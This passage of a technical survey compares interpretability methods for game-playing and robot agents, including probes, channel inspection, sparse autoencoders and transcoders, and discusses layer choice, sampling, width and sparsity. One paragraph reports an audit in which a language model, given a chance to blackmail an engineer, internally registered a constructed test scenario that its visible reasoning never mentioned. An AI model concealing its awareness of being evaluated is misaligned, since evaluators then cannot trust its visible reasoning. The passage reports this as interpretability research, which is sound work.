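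The channels in this network may be unusually easy to interpret because its recurrent layers apply their nonlinear functions to each channel separately, which encourages the network to keep different meanings in different channels during training. By contrast, the part that processes the image has two layers with no nonlinear function between them. Rotating the values passed between those layers, and undoing the rotation in the second layer, would not change the network's behavior, so individual channels there need not mean anything. Taufeeque and colleagues had to multiply the two layers' weights together before they could interpret them. When a network's individual units are not meaningful, researchers need a probe or a dictionary to find meaningful directions.

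### Mazes with one target and with several

Reading individual channels also partly worked on a larger network that moves a mouse through a maze to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese always near the top-right corner, and the agent sometimes goes to that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) moved the cheese and found that the activations of 11 of the 128 channels in a layer halfway through the network changed with its position.

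They then replaced the activity of these eleven channels with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely action at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

Setting one number in one channel to a high value was often enough to send the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. The researchers measured this control by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the chosen square. It averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These are per-step figures, so errors accumulate over a path. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would have a 2.6% chance of completing a ten-step path without deviating. Moving the real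 cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

Inspection by eye can also miss things. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a maze agent from the same line of work. The first layer clearly showed walls, paths and corners. In a later layer, they found channels that responded near the mouse but none that responded only to the cheese. They found deeper layers too hard to interpret visually.

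When the agent had several targets, each channel no longer had a single meaning. A later study used Heist, a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then reaches a gem. The researchers put each item in turn at the end of the same corridor. The same channels were active every time, but their average activation depended on the item.

The explanation was *spatial gating*, in which strongly negative activity covers the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit and fades in each part once the agent has collected the item there. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the researchers set the activity in three arms to zero, and the agent always went to the fourth. The unedited agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time, but when the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in a layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time.

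Neither probes nor dictionaries revealed this mechanism. Probes identified the current target with up to 99.3% accuracy, but not how the network represented it. SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but a single SAE feature, like an original channel, could send the agent to different items depending on its strength. A dictionary separates directions, so if the network distinguishes two targets by the amount of activity along one direction, an accurate dictionary can represent both with one feature. The researchers found the gating by plotting the channels' average activity over whole episodes.

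### When the list of concepts runs out

All these games have few objects, and a person can guess most of what an agent needs to represent. Sparse dictionaries are more attractive when people can't guess this. In 2023, researchers decomposed a 512-neuron layer of a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. Few people would have thought to train a probe for each of these, and looking at single neurons would not have revealed most of them. An agent that plays chess better than the people studying it, or controls a robot from camera images, may well represent things that nobody would think to probe for.

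A sparse dictionary takes considerable effort to train and interpret, even for a small network. A Sokoban probe has 160 weights, while the SAEs trained on the same 32 numbers have roughly 33,000 to 131,000. The researchers tried 60 combinations of settings for each layer. Someone then has to examine hundreds or thousands of features instead of 32 channels.

Recent work on language models has also reopened the question of whether single neurons are hard to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most neurons have one central meaning, and that researchers had mistaken broad concepts for unrelated ones. For example, a neuron that responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars may detect pointed objects. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from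 GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In 2023 the figure was 1.7% of all the model's neurons, though thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions against treating such jumps as like-for-like comparisons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind fairly objects that a neuron might mean something else in combination with others, but this objection also applies to dictionary features.

### Why some laboratories moved on

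Some of the laboratories that developed these methods have changed their priorities. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety, with progress measured on test tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview from September 2026, reports that dictionaries have been disappointing. Different teams obtained different features from the same model, and the features generally did no better than simpler methods in practical uses such as lie detection.

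Anthropic, which had invested heavily in dictionaries, has put more effort into translating activations into text. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs taught the company's researchers a great deal, but that someone still has to interpret their output. The new method trains one module to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description (The Decoder, *AI safety tests have a new problem*). The Decoder reports that Anthropic used the method to audit its language model Claude Opus 4.6 before deployment. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions referred to a constructed scenario, although the model's visible reasoning never mentioned a test. Training rewards the two modules only for rebuilding the activation accurately, so a description that sounds plausible may still be wrong.

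Research on dictionaries continues. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new kind of SAE in June, developed in the company's fellowship programme. The laboratories' decisions also concern language models, which naturally output text. It is unclear how one would train a similar translator for a network trained only on Sokoban boards. For such agents, the laboratories' decisions are weaker evidence than the direct comparisons in Sokoban and Heist, but those comparisons also favoured simpler methods.

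### A rule for choosing

A sensible order is to start with the cheapest method that could answer the question:

1. If the relevant concepts are known and easy to label, train a probe for each. Compare it with a probe on the raw observation, then edit along its direction and compare the effect with that of random directions.
2. If the layer has at most a few hundred units and applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, look at all of them. Change one thing in the environment at a time, and follow the units over whole episodes.
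3. Train a dictionary if important behaviour remains unexplained, or if there are too many units to inspect and no adequate list of concepts. Keep using it only if some of its features predict or change behaviour better than the best single unit and the best probe, or reveal something that neither had found.

The first two steps explain most of the Sokoban network's planning. They don't explain why the agent sometimes leaves one box halfway to its target, pushes another, and then returns to the first, or why moving the agent by one square can change its whole plan. A dictionary trained on that network should be judged by whether it helps explain these decisions, since the channels already show where the boxes are going.

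## Choosing the layer, the data and the kind of dictionary

To explain why the Sokoban agent leaves a box halfway to its target, a researcher first has to decide where to attach the dictionary. The network's three layers run three times before each move, and Taufeeque and colleagues list six stacks of 32 channels that each layer produces on every run. That makes 54 stacks per move, and a dictionary trained on one can miss information in the other 53. The researcher also has to choose which moments to record, because a dictionary can't learn a feature for a situation missing from its training data. Finally, the researcher has to decide what the dictionary should predict, because that determines which questions it can be used to answer.

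### Choosing the layer

In a convolutional network, a layer's activation is a grid with one vector for each image location. Researchers usually train a single dictionary on individual vectors and apply it at every location. The Sokoban autoencoders worked this way, so each feature gave a 10-by-10 map of the board. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) did the same for an image classifier. It sampled 10 locations from each image, shuffled the vectors and trained on them for about 500 passes, or 5 billion examples in total.

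A feature's map may not line up exactly with the board. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found that some features for targets were active one square away from the target, so it also scored shifted versions. A more serious problem is that one location may hold only part of a quantity. A probe that read the whole board predicted the agent's value estimate almost perfectly, but probes that read one square at a time explained only 41.0% to 79.2% of the variance, depending on the layer. A dictionary trained on single squares has the same limitation. Averaging each channel over the board restored the probe's accuracy to at least 95.2%, so a second dictionary trained on these averages might find what the first one missed.

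With a recurrent network, the researcher also has to choose when to record activations. The Sokoban agent may still be revising its plan on the first of its three runs, so a dictionary trained on all three will mix unfinished plans with finished ones. Memory can also increase the number of features. Shi and colleagues discuss a task in which a network has to repeat each input after a fixed delay, so its state must record both what the input was and how long ago it arrived. A dictionary might therefore contain separate features for "wall seen two steps ago" and "wall seen three steps ago".

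A transformer produces one vector per token, and the tokens can be of different kinds, such as the image patches, words and actions in the robot policies of Ahmed and colleagues. Tan and colleagues trained their dictionary only on the tokens at which their shape-sorting agent makes a decision. This devotes the whole dictionary to the choice of move but leaves out the tokens for earlier boards and outcomes, where the network may first encode that a bucket has rejected an object.

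Close to the output, a feature's effect is easier to calculate. DuPlessie, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, studied a deep Q-network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Such a network estimates the value of each action, here nine joystick positions, and picks the highest. The autoencoder reads the last hidden layer, whose 512 numbers h determine the nine values through a single matrix W. Adding α times feature i's direction dᵢ changes the values by

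W(h + αdᵢ) − Wh = αWdᵢ

The change is the same in every state, so a researcher can calculate it once for each feature. For example, one feature is active when the player moves left along the bottom of the screen. It raises the values of continuing left and of turning up, and lowers the value of turning back.

The drawback is that the last layer may hold the network's conclusions without the reasons for them. A quadrotor policy in *Latent Activation Editing* (2025) encodes the drone, its neighbours and obstacles separately, but combines them into a vector of only 30 numbers before the action head. Edits near the output can also disrupt more than intended. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, setting features in the action-producing part of a robot policy to zero brought its success rate close to zero in most tests, regardless of how the researchers had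 chosen the features. They interpret this as broad sensitivity to any disturbance rather than as evidence that the features represent particular events.

Many researchers choose layers in the middle of the network. *Chessformer* (2026) trained a dictionary on the fourth and fifth layers of a chess model, partly to save compute and partly because these layers looked the most interpretable in early tests. The second reason is a little circular, since it favours layers whose contents people already recognise. Training a probe on every layer first can show whether one layer is enough. For a Sokoban network without recurrence, a probe for the direction of box pushes reached an F1 of 63.9% on the best single layer and 84.5% on all layers together, so a dictionary trained on any one of those layers would miss part of the plan.

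### Sampling from rollouts

An agent's rollouts are much more repetitive than the text used to train a language model's dictionary, which can come from millions of unrelated documents. DuPlessie's agent chooses an action only on every fifth frame, because the best move is usually the same in neighbouring frames. If a dictionary trains on every frame, a long walk down an empty corridor adds hundreds of examples but little more information than a single frame.

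The usual remedy is to sample a few moments from each of many episodes and shuffle them. This breaks up the sequences, so researchers should also keep some complete episodes to see when each feature switches on and off. They should be careful about which moments they drop. The Sokoban researchers trained their probes on randomly chosen levels but left out the first five steps of each, because the network was still forming its plan and its activations might be noisy. That makes sense for a probe that detects finished plans, but a dictionary meant to explain how the plan forms would need those steps.

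Repetition also makes a random split between training and test data unreliable. If 90% of frames are assigned to the training set at random, a test frame has a 1 − 0.1² = 99% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours there, so a dictionary that had memorised its training frames would still do well on the test. Splitting by episode prevents this, but it leaves few independent examples of anything rare. With 500 episodes, a 10% test set has 50, and an event that occurs in 2% of episodes will appear in one of them on average. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained a robot policy's autoencoder on all 500 of its rollouts. This gave the autoencoder more failures to learn from but left none of those rollouts for testing whether it reconstructs new episodes equally well.

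Even separate episodes may be copies of each other. Ms. Pac-Man has no randomness, so DuPlessie's agent scores exactly 2,130 points every time if nothing disturbs it. Recording 20,000 games would give 20,000 copies of one game, and splitting by episode would not help. DuPlessie therefore used *sticky actions*, in which the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. The chance of this happening twice in a row, which leaves the agent without control for 15 frames, is 1 in 16. The agent had trained with sticky actions and could learn to choose early. For an agent that had not, the delays themselves would create unfamiliar situations.

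Completely random actions add more variety but distort the data more. DuPlessie used them to train the agent and turned them off when recording data for the autoencoder, so that the games would resemble the agent's normal play. The agent made slightly more errors in states that it rarely reached by itself, so a dictionary trained on many such states may learn features of the agent's mistakes. But if the data has too little variety, a feature can look dead only because the recorded games never reach the states that activate it. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) examines such features in more detail.

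Editing the agent also changes the data, because an edited agent makes different choices and may reach states the original agent never visited. The dictionary may reconstruct activations badly in those states, so it is worth recording some edited episodes and measuring the reconstruction error on them too.

Rare events are often the reason for studying an agent, but they contribute little to the training loss. Suppose a feature for an imminent collision has strength 1 and is active on one frame in 10,000. Leaving it out of the dictionary raises the average squared error by only 0.0001. If the researcher gives those frames 100 times the normal weight, leaving it out raises the weighted average by about 0.01, so training favours including the feature much more strongly. However, several features may then fit details of the few recorded collisions. Weighting also makes the features seem active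 more often than they are, so tests of precision and reconstruction should use unweighted episodes.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* includes a method that avoids this distortion. After the dictionary has been trained, the method ranks features by how closely their activity lines up with events. It can't find a feature for an event if the dictionary never learned one.

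### What each kind of dictionary predicts

Besides the SAE and the transcoder, researchers use three kinds of dictionary that connect several layers or positions:

| Kind | Input | What it predicts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation | The same activation | What information is present here? |
| Per-layer transcoder | The input to an MLP sublayer | That sublayer's output | What does this sublayer compute? |
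| Cross-layer transcoder | The inputs to several MLP sublayers | The output of each, using features from that layer and earlier ones | Which later layers does a feature affect directly? |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers, joined together | The same activations | Which features do the layers share? |
| Sparse attention replacement | The activations that enter an attention sublayer, at all positions | That sublayer's output | Which positions does the information come from? |

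For a cross-layer transcoder, the predicted output of layer j is

ŷⱼ = cⱼ + D₁ⱼf₁ + D₂ⱼf₂ + … + Dⱼⱼfⱼ

where fᵢ is the code computed from layer i's input, and Dᵢⱼ is the decoder from layer i to layer j. If one layer detects a threat and the next three layers strengthen the signal, per-layer transcoders may represent this as a chain of four features. A cross-layer transcoder can represent it as one. The explanation is shorter, but it may hide steps that the network really performs. The method is also expensive, since n layers need n(n + 1)/2 decoders, or 21 for six layers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that per-layer transcoders can also be used to trace circuits, the chains of features behind a behaviour, and uses them to do so in language models.

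A crosscoder would suit the Sokoban network whose plan is spread over several layers, because it can represent one planned push with a single feature. It would not identify the layer that computed the push.

None of these methods explains attention, which moves information between tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues show how to trace a transcoder feature through an attention head. An earlier token's contribution to the later feature is the attention score multiplied by the dot product of the feature's encoder row and the vector that the head copies from that token. This measures what the head moved but doesn't explain the attention score, which is taken from the original network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) combines transcoders with a sparse replacement for attention, which is meant to break down the attention score too.

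### A test with known features

Researchers usually can't check whether a dictionary has found the right features, because nobody knows what they are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this problem by building a small language model whose features are known. Each of its five MLP sublayers has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK step leaves only eight active on each token. Each active neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the sublayer's output, so the output is a weighted sum of eight known vectors.

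The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Another language model described each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to pick out new examples that would activate it. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

The team trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle sublayer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. Both had to produce the sublayer's output. The SAE received that output as its input, while the transcoder received the sublayer's input. For each of the true vectors uᵢ, the team found the most similar learned direction rⱼ and averaged the similarities:

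score = (1/8,192) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ)

The transcoder scored 0.709, 52.6% higher than the SAE's 0.465, and its reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower. This is surprising because the SAE appears to have the easier task. Its input is the same vector it has to reconstruct, and a dictionary made of the true vectors was among the solutions it could have learned. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can reconstruct outputs well with directions that are merely convenient, whereas a transcoder also has to predict from the sublayer's input which neurons will be active.

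An obvious objection is that the transcoder has the same structure as the sublayer it imitates. The team therefore repeated the comparison with settings that didn't match:

| Setting | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 4 active features | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| 16 active features | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, average of 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 |

BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between inputs, and Matryoshka dictionaries train on several reconstruction errors at once. The transcoder performed better in every comparison, which answers part of the objection, but each version was still a single wide, sparse layer like the original.

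The scores are also less impressive in absolute terms. A similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, and 0.465 to 62 degrees. With this many features in 256 dimensions, random directions would score about 0.24. Both dictionaries had the correct number of features, a number nobody would know for a real agent. The result is a good reason to try a transcoder first when studying what a layer computes, but it comes from a small model trained on children's stories.

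### Rules in an Othello network

Board games allow a different check, because features can be compared with exact facts about the position. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on about 5.7 million random games to predict legal moves on a 6-by-6 board. The training used no reinforcement learning or reward, so the network's features can reflect the rules of Othello but not strategy. When a position had k legal moves, 99.62% of the network's top k predictions were legal.

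Zhang trained a transcoder for each MLP sublayer and an SAE for the output of each layer. Each dictionary had 8,192 features for 128-dimensional activations. The training loss measured how well the network predicted moves with the dictionary inserted, rather than how accurately the dictionary reconstructed the activations, and included a penalty on the number of active features. The network's accuracy stayed above 99.2% with any one dictionary inserted.

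To label the features, Zhang used about 700 yes-or-no facts, such as "the opponent has a piece on square 8" or "nobody has played on square 16". For each feature, a decision tree tried to predict from these facts when the feature would be active. These are the shares of the analysed features that the trees predicted with an F1 above 0.99 or above 0.90:

| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | SAE, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | SAE, above 0.90 |
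|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 35.8% | 84.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 28.2% | 75.7% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 67.5% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 15.4% | 48.7% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 10.2% | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 6.8% | 70.8% | 43.3% |

Features that follow an almost exact rule become much rarer in later layers. The comparison between the SAE and the transcoder is less clear because it depends on the threshold. At the stricter threshold, the SAE has the larger share from layer 1 onwards. At 0.90, the transcoder has the larger share in four of the six layers, although in layer 5 most of its trees are too complicated for a person to follow.

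The SAE's lead at the stricter threshold is compatible with the result from the Sparse Transformer. A layer's output includes information carried over from earlier layers, so an SAE can find simple facts that the layer did not compute. For example, one SAE feature in layer 2 is active until somebody plays on square 16. The trees test whether a feature matches a fact about the game, which is closer to what an SAE is meant to find. A transcoder feature may describe one step in working out which pieces to flip, and the list of 700 facts may not include that step.

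The F1 scores are probably too high for whole games, because Zhang fitted the trees to samples with equal numbers of active and inactive examples. In layer 0, transcoder features that are ever active are active on about 2.5% of positions on average. A rule that correctly flags 99% of those positions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would have an F1 of 0.99 on a balanced sample but 0.83 on whole games. A rule with no false positives would have the same F1 on both.

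The experiment also shows that the layer with the clearest features may be the wrong one to edit. Linear probes recovered the board state with 79.0% accuracy from layer 0 and 98.0% from layer 4. Zhang set nine layer 4 transcoder features related to an opponent's piece on square 8 to zero. This raised the probability of a move that would be legal only without that piece from 0.02% to 7.37%. Similar edits in layers 2 and 3 left it below 0.1%. Layer 0 was the right layer for changing the model's representation of the move just played. Exchanging the layer 0 features for "the move is 32" and "the move is 18" raised the probability of a reply legal only after move 18 from 0.05% to 14.1%. Zhang made all the edits in a single game, so it is unclear how often they would work.

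### JumpReLU or TopK

Every kind of dictionary also needs a rule for which features may be active. TopK fixes their number at k, while JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and lets the number vary. BatchTopK is a compromise that keeps the strongest features across a batch of inputs, with an average of k per input.

Suppose three features have strengths 3, 0.2 and 0.1 in a quiet moment, and 3, 2.5 and 2 when an enemy attacks. TopK with k = 2 keeps the insignificant 0.2 in the quiet moment and drops the 2 during the attack. JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps one feature in the quiet moment and three during the attack. BatchTopK with k = 2 does the same if the batch consists of these two moments. If a batch contains only quiet moments, BatchTopK has to keep some insignificant features, which is another reason to shuffle rollouts.

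In Zhang's early experiments with TopK, simple positions at the start and end of a game activated as many features as complex ones, and the extra activity made features much harder to interpret. With JumpReLU, about 15 features were active in simple positions and about 40 in complex ones.

However, JumpReLU is harder to train. With the optimiser's usual momentum, the thresholds overshot and switched off too many features. The network's accuracy fell from 99.5% to about 98.4%. Changing the weight of the sparsity penalty had almost no effect, so Zhang could not choose the sparsity level. DuPlessie chose TopK partly to avoid this difficulty.

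*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that no single type of SAE suits every kind of data, because each type makes assumptions about how concepts are arranged and misses concepts that violate them. This fits the results from the Sparse Transformer, where SAEs scored 0.464 on average with TopK and 0.411 with BatchTopK. Exactly eight neurons are active on every token in that model, so TopK's assumption of a fixed number is correct. That assumption is unlikely to hold for an agent that alternates between long quiet stretches and sudden decisions.

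## Choosing the number of features and the sparsity level

Before training, the researcher also has to set the dictionary's width and sparsity level. Existing dictionaries for agents give little guidance. Tan and colleagues' dictionary for a shape-sorting agent is at least 34 times as wide as the activation, while DuPlessie's dictionary for Ms. Pac-Man is 4 times as wide. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* uses 2,048 features for a robot policy, the same number DuPlessie uses for a small game-playing network, with 64 active at a time instead of 50. Most of the evidence on how these choices go wrong comes from language models and from artificial data whose true features are known.

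### Too few features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when features are correlated, a narrow dictionary mixes parts of the missing features into the ones it has. They call this *hedging*, and it is worse than learning the most common features correctly and omitting the rest.

Suppose a ghost is near Ms. Pac-Man on 40% of frames, and on a quarter of those the player can eat it. Let (1, 0) stand for "ghost near" and (0, 1) for "ghost edible". The activation is then (1, 0) on 30% of frames, (1, 1) on 10% and zero on the rest, which are frequencies that Chanin and colleagues used in one of their calculations. The dictionary has a single feature, which reads and writes along the same direction of length 1. If that direction makes an angle θ with "ghost near", the average squared error is

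0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The correct feature has θ = 0 and an error of 0.1. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when θ is about 17 degrees and the direction is (0.96, 0.29). Training therefore favours a "ghost near" feature that is partly "ghost edible". An experimenter who strengthened it to make the agent flee would also strengthen a reason to attack.

A sparsity penalty does not prevent this mixing, because an edible ghost is always a near ghost, so mixing the two does not make the feature active more often. When two features tend to exclude each other, the dictionary mixes a negative amount of the missing feature into the other.

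One test for hedging in language models involved adding 64 features to trained dictionaries and continuing training. Without hedging, the new features should not have changed the old ones. Instead, the old features' directions moved more along the new ones than along random directions. The effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below, but was still present at 65,536, the largest width tested.

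### Too many features

When the number of features is increased, a general feature can *split* into narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Splitting like this is fairly harmless, since a person can find both features and treat them as a group.

*Absorption* is harder to notice. In the same language model, a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" carried the first-letter information. Ablating that feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Removing the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature before ablating it eliminated this effect.

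The sparsity penalty causes absorption. When the ghost is edible, the activation is (1, 1). Two features reconstruct it with a strength of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. One feature of length 1 along (1, 1) reconstructs it equally well with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty is therefore lower if "ghost near" stays inactive whenever the ghost is edible. A person would still label the feature "ghost near", because that label would be right on most frames. Ablating the feature would then have no effect near edible ghosts, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores them.

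Absorption occurred in every dictionary the team tested, and was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Making a dictionary narrower reduces absorption but increases hedging, so changing the width alone can't remove both. Absorption, like splitting, could explain the low recall of the Sokoban dictionary's feature for "left".

Wide dictionaries also tend to contain dead features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that up to 90% of features died without preventive measures. They initialized each feature's encoder row to equal its decoder direction and added an *auxiliary loss*, which trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With both measures, only 7% of features died in a dictionary of 16 million. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) applies a similar loss to robot models, with a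 weight of 1/32.

### The wrong sparsity level

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the dictionary with the lower reconstruction error at a given number of active features can be the wrong one. Researchers have often chosen dictionaries by this comparison and treated the sparsity level as a matter of taste.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE with a sparsity level of 11 recovered all of them. At 18, the SAE still learned many correct features, but at 5 every feature it learned was a mixture. They then built a dictionary from the true features and allowed only five to be active at a time. Its error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at that level. When too few features may be active, an SAE can reduce its error by mixing together features that often occur together.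 They prove that the correct dictionary is then not a local minimum, so training moves away from it.

Starting with too few active features is also hard to correct later. SAEs that began with 20 active features and gradually moved to 11 recovered the true features, while those that began with 2 still had many wrong ones at the end. Steering with a mixed feature strengthens several concepts at once, possibly in combinations that never occur.

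Mixed features share components, so their directions overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest measuring the average overlap between pairs of decoder directions:

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

In the artificial data, c was lowest at the true sparsity level of 11. In two language models, c rose steeply below about 200 active features, and dictionaries near that point were also the best at detecting labelled concepts. Many published dictionaries have fewer than 100 active features. The minimum can be broad, so c is better for ruling out bad levels than for finding the best one.

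This test is useful for agents because it needs no labels, but it should include only live features. If 80% of features are dead, only 4% of pairs contain two live features, so the average mostly reflects directions the dictionary never uses.

There may also be no single correct sparsity level. At 750 active features, some features in one language-model dictionary seemed to be active too often and others not often enough. JumpReLU may help because it has a separate threshold for each feature. On the artificial data, it stayed close to the correct level over a wide range of penalty weights. Zhang's Othello dictionaries also changed little with the penalty weight, which may have been a good sign.

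### Scaling laws from language models

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the error at width m with k active features:

L(m, k) = A m^(−α) + B

ln A = −0.50 + 0.26 ln k

α = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

ln B = −1.32 − 0.085 ln k

L is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. For k = 50, the formula becomes 1.68 m^(−0.18) + 0.19. Doubling the number of features m reduces the first term by about 12% and leaves the second unchanged, so going from 1 million to 16 million features lowers the predicted error only from 0.33 to 0.27. The exponent α grows with k, so adding features helps more when more of them can be active. The formula applies only while k is small compared with the dimension of the activation, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that dimension.

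*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports the same kind of curve on a much smaller scale. For astronomy abstracts with 16 active features, the error is 0.61 m^(−0.12), so each doubling of the total number of features, m, reduces it by about 8%. A curve of this shape has no bend where the dictionary becomes complete, so we can't use the error alone to decide when to stop adding features.

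### Where the extra features go

A dictionary's error can fall without the dictionary finding new concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) starts with features that are either present or absent. In this case, the best dictionary of width m represents the m most common features. If the i-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the loss falls roughly as m^(−α).

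Other features are *manifolds*, which vary continuously, such as an angle around a circle. A dictionary can keep reducing its error on a circle by adding features, each active on a shorter arc. Suppose n features reduce the error on a manifold to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, common manifolds take up a growing share of the dictionary. In a simulation with one such manifold, a dictionary with 100 million entries represented only 3 million distinct features.

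Minimizing average error can favor adding more features for a common variable over adding one for a rare event. This could be a serious problem for agents. For example, a drone has a heading on every frame, while a collision warning might occur on one frame in 10,000. Suppose n features leave an error of 1/n on the heading, and the warning has strength 1. Going from n to n + 1 heading features lowers the average error by 1/(n(n + 1)), and adding the collision feature lowers it by 0.0001. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the dictionary with the lowest error includes a collision feature only once it has about 100 heading features.

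Researchers don't yet know whether real dictionaries behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues used artificial manifolds that also varied in distance from the origin, the error stopped falling after relatively few features. A researcher can check for the problem by looking for many nearly parallel decoder directions.

The shape of the activations also changes from layer to layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two language models. The benefit of extra width differed between layers, and the curvature of the activations predicted that benefit better than the layer's depth did. They then trained dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces. The number of dimensions in a surface mainly determined how quickly the error fell with width, and its curvature mainly determined the error left at the largest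 width. The effect of curvature makes sense because a sum of a few fixed directions can't follow a curved surface exactly.

None of these studies measured an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The constants for GPT-4 are unlikely to apply to a network that tracks positions and speeds, but the warnings probably still apply. A width that suits one layer may also be wrong for the next.

### Dead features in Ms. Pac-Man

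The most direct evidence from agents is DuPlessie's study of 24 deep Q-networks, each with its own dictionary. The networks had fewer than 880,000 weights each and trained for 20,000 games. Their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. Each network then played another 20,000 games to provide activations from its 512-unit layer. Each dictionary had 2,048 features and used TopK with k = 50. DuPlessie counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 2,500 games.

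By this measure, about 70–85% of the features were dead, which leaves roughly 307 to 614 live ones. In 17 of the 24 dictionaries, there were fewer live features than units in the layer. This is surprising because an SAE is supposed to separate more features than there are units.

The dead features also make the live ones busier, because 50 features are active on every frame however many are dead:

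| Features that share the activity | Average share of frames on which each is active |
|---|---|
| 2,048 (none dead) | 2.4% |
| 614 (70% dead) | 8.1% |
| 512 | 9.8% |
| 307 (85% dead) | 16.3% |

DuPlessie considers features unlikely to be interpretable if they are active on more than about 10% of frames or fewer than about 0.1%. In the 17 dictionaries with fewer than 512 live features, the average live feature is active on more than 9.8% of frames, which is near or above the upper limit. A few features that are active on most frames may account for much of this average. If 20 of 400 live features were active on every frame, the other 380 would average 7.9%.

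DuPlessie found that many live features fell within the limits and that most of those were interpretable, although a large minority were not. One interpretable feature, feature 748, is active on 7.97% of frames, most strongly when the player leaves the bottom-right corner after taking a power-up. It makes the agent less likely to move down or to the right, where the player has already collected many of the points.

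The best agents tended to have a moderate number of live features, while agents with very few or very many tended to score lower. A quadratic curve fitted to the 24 scores had an R² of 0.332 (adjusted R² = 0.268, p = 0.0146). DuPlessie suggests that the number of live features may reflect the "true" number the game requires, and that so many features are dead because more live ones would not help.

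### Is there a true number of features?

The curve is weak support for this idea. It leaves two-thirds of the variation in scores unexplained, and a few agents at either end could produce the bend. DuPlessie writes that one would intuitively expect more live features to accompany better play, but the p-value only tests whether the curve predicts scores better than a constant does, not whether it fits better than a straight line. If the quadratic was chosen after seeing the data, the p-value is also too low. Each agent had only one dictionary, so differences between agents can't be separated from chance differences in dictionary training.

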